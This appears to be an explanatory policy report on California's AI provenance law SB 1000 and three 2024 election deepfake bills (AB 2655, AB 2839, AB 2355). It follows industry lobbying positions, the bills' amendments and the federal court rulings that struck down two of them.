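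The Assembly passed SB 1000 by 72 votes to 0 on 25 August, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It took effect at once, but later than intended. The original law had already been in force for eight weeks, including the duty to offer visible labels, which TechNet called unfeasible.

SB 1000 removed that duty and the user threshold, so the law now covers any generative AI system open to the public in California. Legislative staff said this change would extend the law to people who download and modify open-source systems. Minor edits such as cropping or colour changes do not require a mark. Providers can send users to another company's checking tool instead of building one. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people are exempt until 2029.

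TechNet's last documented position is "support if amended". CalMatters lists it under "support", but also lists the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy there, which had asked for changes too. Legislative staff did not include TechNet among the supporters they confirmed on 25 August, and they recorded no opposition.

### How the feasibility claim has held up

By 2026 Becker himself was saying that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough" to withstand attacks or some routine changes to a file, such as compression. That supports much of what TechNet had said about reliability in 2024. Assembly staff still described watermarking as "in its infancy" in June 2026, but they had copied most of that passage from their 2024 analysis, so their description is weak evidence that the technology had not progressed.

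OpenAI had announced before the April 2024 hearing that it would add C2PA metadata to images made with ChatGPT and its DALL-E 3 model, though adding a mark does not ensure that it lasts. Meta had committed to labelling images on its platforms when it could detect industry-standard signs of AI. In 2026 Becker argued that the law should extend to smaller providers because current provenance standards cost little to implement compared with developing a model. He gave no figures, and smaller companies may find the cost harder to bear.

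The Legislature has increasingly written this difference into the law. In 2024 it qualified only the requirements for what details a mark had to carry and how durable it had to be. Under SB 1000, the whole duty to include a hidden mark applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The marking rules still do not cover text, the subject of TechNet's most specific objection.

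## Election deepfakes: AB 2655, AB 2839 and AB 2355

On 3 April 2024, TechNet co-signed three letters on election deepfakes to the Assembly's elections committee. CCIA wrote all three, each on behalf of a slightly different coalition. TechNet opposed AB 2655, which applies to large online platforms. It offered to support two other bills if legislators amended them: AB 2839, which applies to people who distribute deceptive election material, and AB 2355, which applies to political committees that use AI in advertisements. In each letter, the signatories wanted the law to place responsibility on the person who deceives voters, not on platforms.

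### One faked video under three laws

Suppose that a month before an election, someone posts a realistic AI-generated video on a large social network. It shows a candidate for the state Assembly admitting to taking a bribe, which never happened. The three laws, as enacted, would work like this:

- Under AB 2655, the candidate reports the video to the network, which must reply within 36 hours. If the video meets the law's tests, the network has 72 hours from the report to remove it, according to CalChamber's *Coalition Seeks Veto of Election Disinformation Bill Based on Incorrect Assumptions*. If it leaves the video up, the candidate can ask a court to order its removal.
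- Under AB 2839, the candidate can sue the person who posted the video, both for damages and for an order to stop distributing it. So can anyone who received it. They must prove that the poster knew the video was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- AB 2355 applies only if a political committee created the video, or was the first to publish or distribute it, as an advertisement. The committee must then add a notice that AI has generated or substantially altered it. The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign regulator, can take action against a committee that leaves it out.

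If the video in this example appeared six months before the election, AB 2655 would require a label instead of removal, and AB 2839 would not apply. AB 2655's removal rule might not cover a video of a first-time candidate for mayor. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) explains that the law counts only people running for federal or state office as candidates. If the poster is anonymous or abroad, the candidate may have nobody to sue under AB 2839, and only the platform is easy to reach.

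### The coalition's case against AB 2655

TechNet signed letters against AB 2655 on 3 April and 11 June, and a veto request on 3 September. Their main argument hardly changed. In April, CCIA wrote that the bill rested on "the false assumption that online platforms definitively know" whether someone has manipulated content. It called detection "an evolving and imperfect science" and doubted that most platforms had the expertise to decide which election information was accurate.

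Oakland Privacy made the second point more concretely. In comments that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted, it asked how a platform could know everything every candidate in every city and county had said and everywhere they had been. A detection tool might show that AI had made a video, but not whether the candidate had said the same words elsewhere.

The coalition also objected to the 36-hour deadline. It pointed to AB 1394, a 2023 California law on child sexual abuse material, which gives platforms 36 hours to confirm a report but 30 days to reach a final decision. In September it added that platforms can recognise known abuse images from their hashes, while judging political content is far more subjective. The comparison shows how demanding AB 2655 was, but a 30-day limit would have been little use in an election. In the bribery example, the platform could have waited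 until about election day to decide.

Another worry was that platforms would remove too much for fear of lawsuits. The bill let people sue over posts a platform left up, but gave ordinary users no similar right when a platform wrongly took down a lawful post.

The coalition also complained that the threshold of one million Californian users would probably exclude smaller services such as Truth Social and Parler. It wanted duties that every company in the sector could manage. This objection is in tension with the others, since a law that leads platforms to suppress lawful speech would do more damage if it covered more platforms.

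The coalition argued that platforms would face "an endless cycle" of removals if the law did not hold the deceivers accountable. It preferred a 2023 Washington state law, SB 5152, which requires the sponsor of a campaign message to disclose manipulated media. Companies that merely carry the message are liable only if they remove the disclosure.

### The sponsor's answer

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of the campaign group California Common Cause, sponsored AB 2655. CITED told the Senate committee that the bill asked platforms only to stop "obviously, demonstrably untrue and provably false content" close to elections, not to judge controversial opinions. It believed that platforms could comply with tools they already had, though it did not name the tools in the passages that staff quoted. It also said that platforms already faced similar duties under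 the European Union's Digital Services Act. CITED defended the user threshold by arguing that the largest platforms could spread disinformation furthest.

Assemblymember Marc Berman argued that AI had made convincing fakes so easy to produce that platforms had to restrict them before they deceived voters. In *Bill to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes Passes Legislature*, published by Berman's office, Jonathan Mehta Stein of California Common Cause added that companies that profit from hosting political debate have a responsibility to protect it.

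CITED's list of likely culprits included foreign states and online trolls, a problem the coalition's letters don't adequately address. Making the deceiver liable works well against an identifiable campaign with assets, but a California court can do little about someone it cannot identify or reach.

### How AB 2655 narrowed

| Issue | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Candidates, elected officials, elections officials and government lawyers, instead of any resident who had reported the content | By 11 June |
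| Standard of proof | "Clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases | By 11 June |
| Platform's knowledge | Platform must know that the content qualifies or recklessly disregard the truth; "should know" is no longer enough | July |
| Remedies | Court orders only, without attorneys' fees | July |
| Keeping content | No duty to keep blocked or labelled content for five years and share it with state agencies and researchers | July |
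| Private messages | No duty to block the "sending" of content | July |
| Candidates' deepfakes of themselves | No duty to host them | July |
| Trigger and deadline | Platforms act on a complaint, with 72 hours to remove or label the content | By the final bill |

The dates in July mark when Berman agreed to the changes. The 36-hour deadline for replying to a report stayed in the bill.

In its June letter, CCIA welcomed the first two changes but said many concerns remained. The coalition had not asked in April or June to end the five-year retention rule or the ban on sending. Senate staff had raised both as privacy problems, pointing out that the ban could force platforms to scan private messages.

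One of staff's two larger legal worries was Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Supporters of AB 2655 argued that a court order was different from damages. Staff replied that some courts, including the California Supreme Court, had applied Section 230 even when plaintiffs sought only an order, though the question was not settled nationally.

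The other worry was that AB 2655 might violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court allows officials to recover damages for false statements about their official conduct only if the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Staff thought the bill's "should know" test was closer to negligence. Berman's July amendments addressed this problem, but staff still expected a court challenge.

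### What TechNet supported instead

TechNet registered full support for AB 2355 only after changes to the bill. In April, CCIA's *Joint Comment Letter CA AB 2355* (2024) requested two exemptions on behalf of CCIA, TechNet, SIIA and the California Chamber. The first was for platforms and broadcasters that carry advertisements. The second was for publicly available AI tools that simply give users the content they ask for, since a developer cannot predict how each user will use it.

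By June, the bill's disclosure duty applied only to political committees, which largely removed both concerns. On 12 June, CCIA's *Joint Comment Letter for CA AB 2355* (2024) said that CCIA, SIIA and TechNet were "proud to support" the bill after its 11 June amendments.

TechNet took a position on AB 2839 in the spring, though it appears on neither the support nor the opposition list in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's July analysis. In CCIA's *Joint Comment Letter CA AB 2839* (2024), TechNet and the same three partners offered "support, if amended". They praised the bill for putting liability on whoever first publishes deceptive content, and asked for an explicit exemption for internet services and broadcasters. The California Assembly Committee on Elections (2024) listed "TechNet (if amended)" under support for its hearing on 10 April.

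The opponents at that hearing were the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress, which said it would drop its opposition if legislators amended the bill. By July, Senate staff listed the opponents as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Motion Picture Association, the Streaming Innovation Alliance, DirecTV and Dish Network. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the bill burdened websites and newspapers that republished a fake, even unknowingly. TechNet's coalition wanted to protect some of the same companies but chose to negotiate as a supporter of the bill.

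The April offer is weak evidence of TechNet's view of the final law, which was broader. In April, the bill named television, radio, telephone, text messages and print, and CITED described its targets as "offline deepfakes". As enacted, it also allowed lawsuits against social media users over their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The April bill exempted satire and parody, while the final law required a label on them. The final law did exempt websites and broadcasters from damages, which was part of the exemption TechNet's coalition wanted.

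### The veto request

CCIA (2024) wrote to Newsom on 3 September on behalf of five groups, including TechNet, asking him to veto AB 2655. It acknowledged that legislators had limited who could sue and raised the standard of proof, but did not mention that the attorney general and local prosecutors could also sue, or that courts could no longer award attorneys' fees. It still warned of "broad liability", although a platform now faced at most a court order and the cost of fighting it.

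The groups also spelled out a constitutional argument for the first time, having written only of "open expression" in April and June. They argued that platforms would over-block political speech, which is central to the First Amendment, and questioned whether the bill could "withstand constitutional scrutiny".

The coalition told Newsom that AB 2355 should be the "key mechanism" for dealing with harmful election content at its source. But the bill is modest. It requires a notice from political committees and does not remove any content, so it would not affect a deepfake from an anonymous account or a foreign government. AB 2839 came closer to what the coalition had called for, because it made the deceiver liable. The Legislature had passed it on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *Elections* (2024), but the letter does not mention it.

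None of the three letters against AB 2655 cites Section 230, which is odd for a coalition of trade groups representing internet companies. Other opponents did raise it. Three days later, LaRoe and Loy (2024), writing for the First Amendment Coalition, a free speech group, told Newsom that federal law might well override the bill. The trade groups may have thought a free speech argument was more likely to persuade a governor, or they may have been saving Section 230 for court.

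### The lawsuits

Newsom signed all three bills on 17 September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. In July, Kohls had posted a parody of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign with an AI imitation of her voice, and Newsom had responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal".

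Kohls challenged AB 2655 and AB 2839 but not AB 2355. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued on 30 September. Elon Musk's X Corp. challenged AB 2655 in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on 14 November, and the video platform Rumble followed later that month. The *Kohls v. Bonta* docket in Pollard (2025) shows that Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, had combined the cases by the end of the year. It also shows that the state agreed to a series of pauses in enforcing AB 2655, starting in November 2024, before the law took effect.

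| Date | Law | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | AB 2839 | Temporary block on all but a rule for audio-only content | Probable First Amendment violation |
| 5 August 2025, with final judgment on 20 August | AB 2655 | Permanent ban on enforcing it against X Corp. and Rumble | Section 230 |
| 28 August 2025 | AB 2655 | Agreed order not to enforce it against any online service that Section 230 covers | Followed the ruling of 5 August |
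| 29 August 2025 | AB 2839 | Permanent injunction | First Amendment, and vague terms |

Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* quotes Mendez as writing in October 2024 that most of AB 2839 "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel".

On AB 2655, the judge concluded that "the entire statute is preempted", according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) did not rule on the First Amendment claims. The following week, the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) extended the protection from enforcement to services such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. That agreement ends if an appeals court overturns the judgment.

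AB 2839 failed for different reasons. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that the law did not use the least restrictive means of protecting them. It punished fakes that could harm a candidate but ignored those that flattered one, and it set stricter rules for some speakers than for others. When the state compared the law to bans on defamation and fraud, Mendez replied that AB 2839 covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm and did not require anyone to have relied on the content or been injured.

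### The appeal, and TechNet's absence

The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025, and in January 2026 asked the court to reinstate AB 2655, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports. The state argued that the law did not treat platforms as publishers, because it gave them no choice about removing a video that met its tests. X Corp. replied that a platform must first judge whether a video meets those tests, and that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's discretion over users' posts.

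The briefs concern AB 2655, so the ruling against AB 2839 appears to stand. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page lists no appeal decision since the March 2026 briefs. The August 2025 orders still prevent the state from enforcing AB 2655 against platforms, unless the Ninth Circuit has since overturned the judgment.

TechNet was not a party to the case, and the trial court docket shows no brief from it. NetChoice, which had signed all three letters against AB 2655, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Campaign Legal Center supported the state. On appeal, *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supported the plaintiffs. TechFreedom and TechNet are separate groups.

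The coalition opposed AB 2655, and Mendez struck it down under Section 230, a ground the coalition's letters never raised. He did not need to decide whether platforms can reliably detect deepfakes or whether 36 hours is too short. His First Amendment ruling struck down AB 2839, which TechNet had once offered to support because it placed liability on the deceiver. Shifting responsibility from platforms to speakers avoids most Section 230 problems, but the state then punishes political speech directly. AB 2355 avoids much of that difficulty by requiring only a notice, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had seen little First Amendment risk in it.
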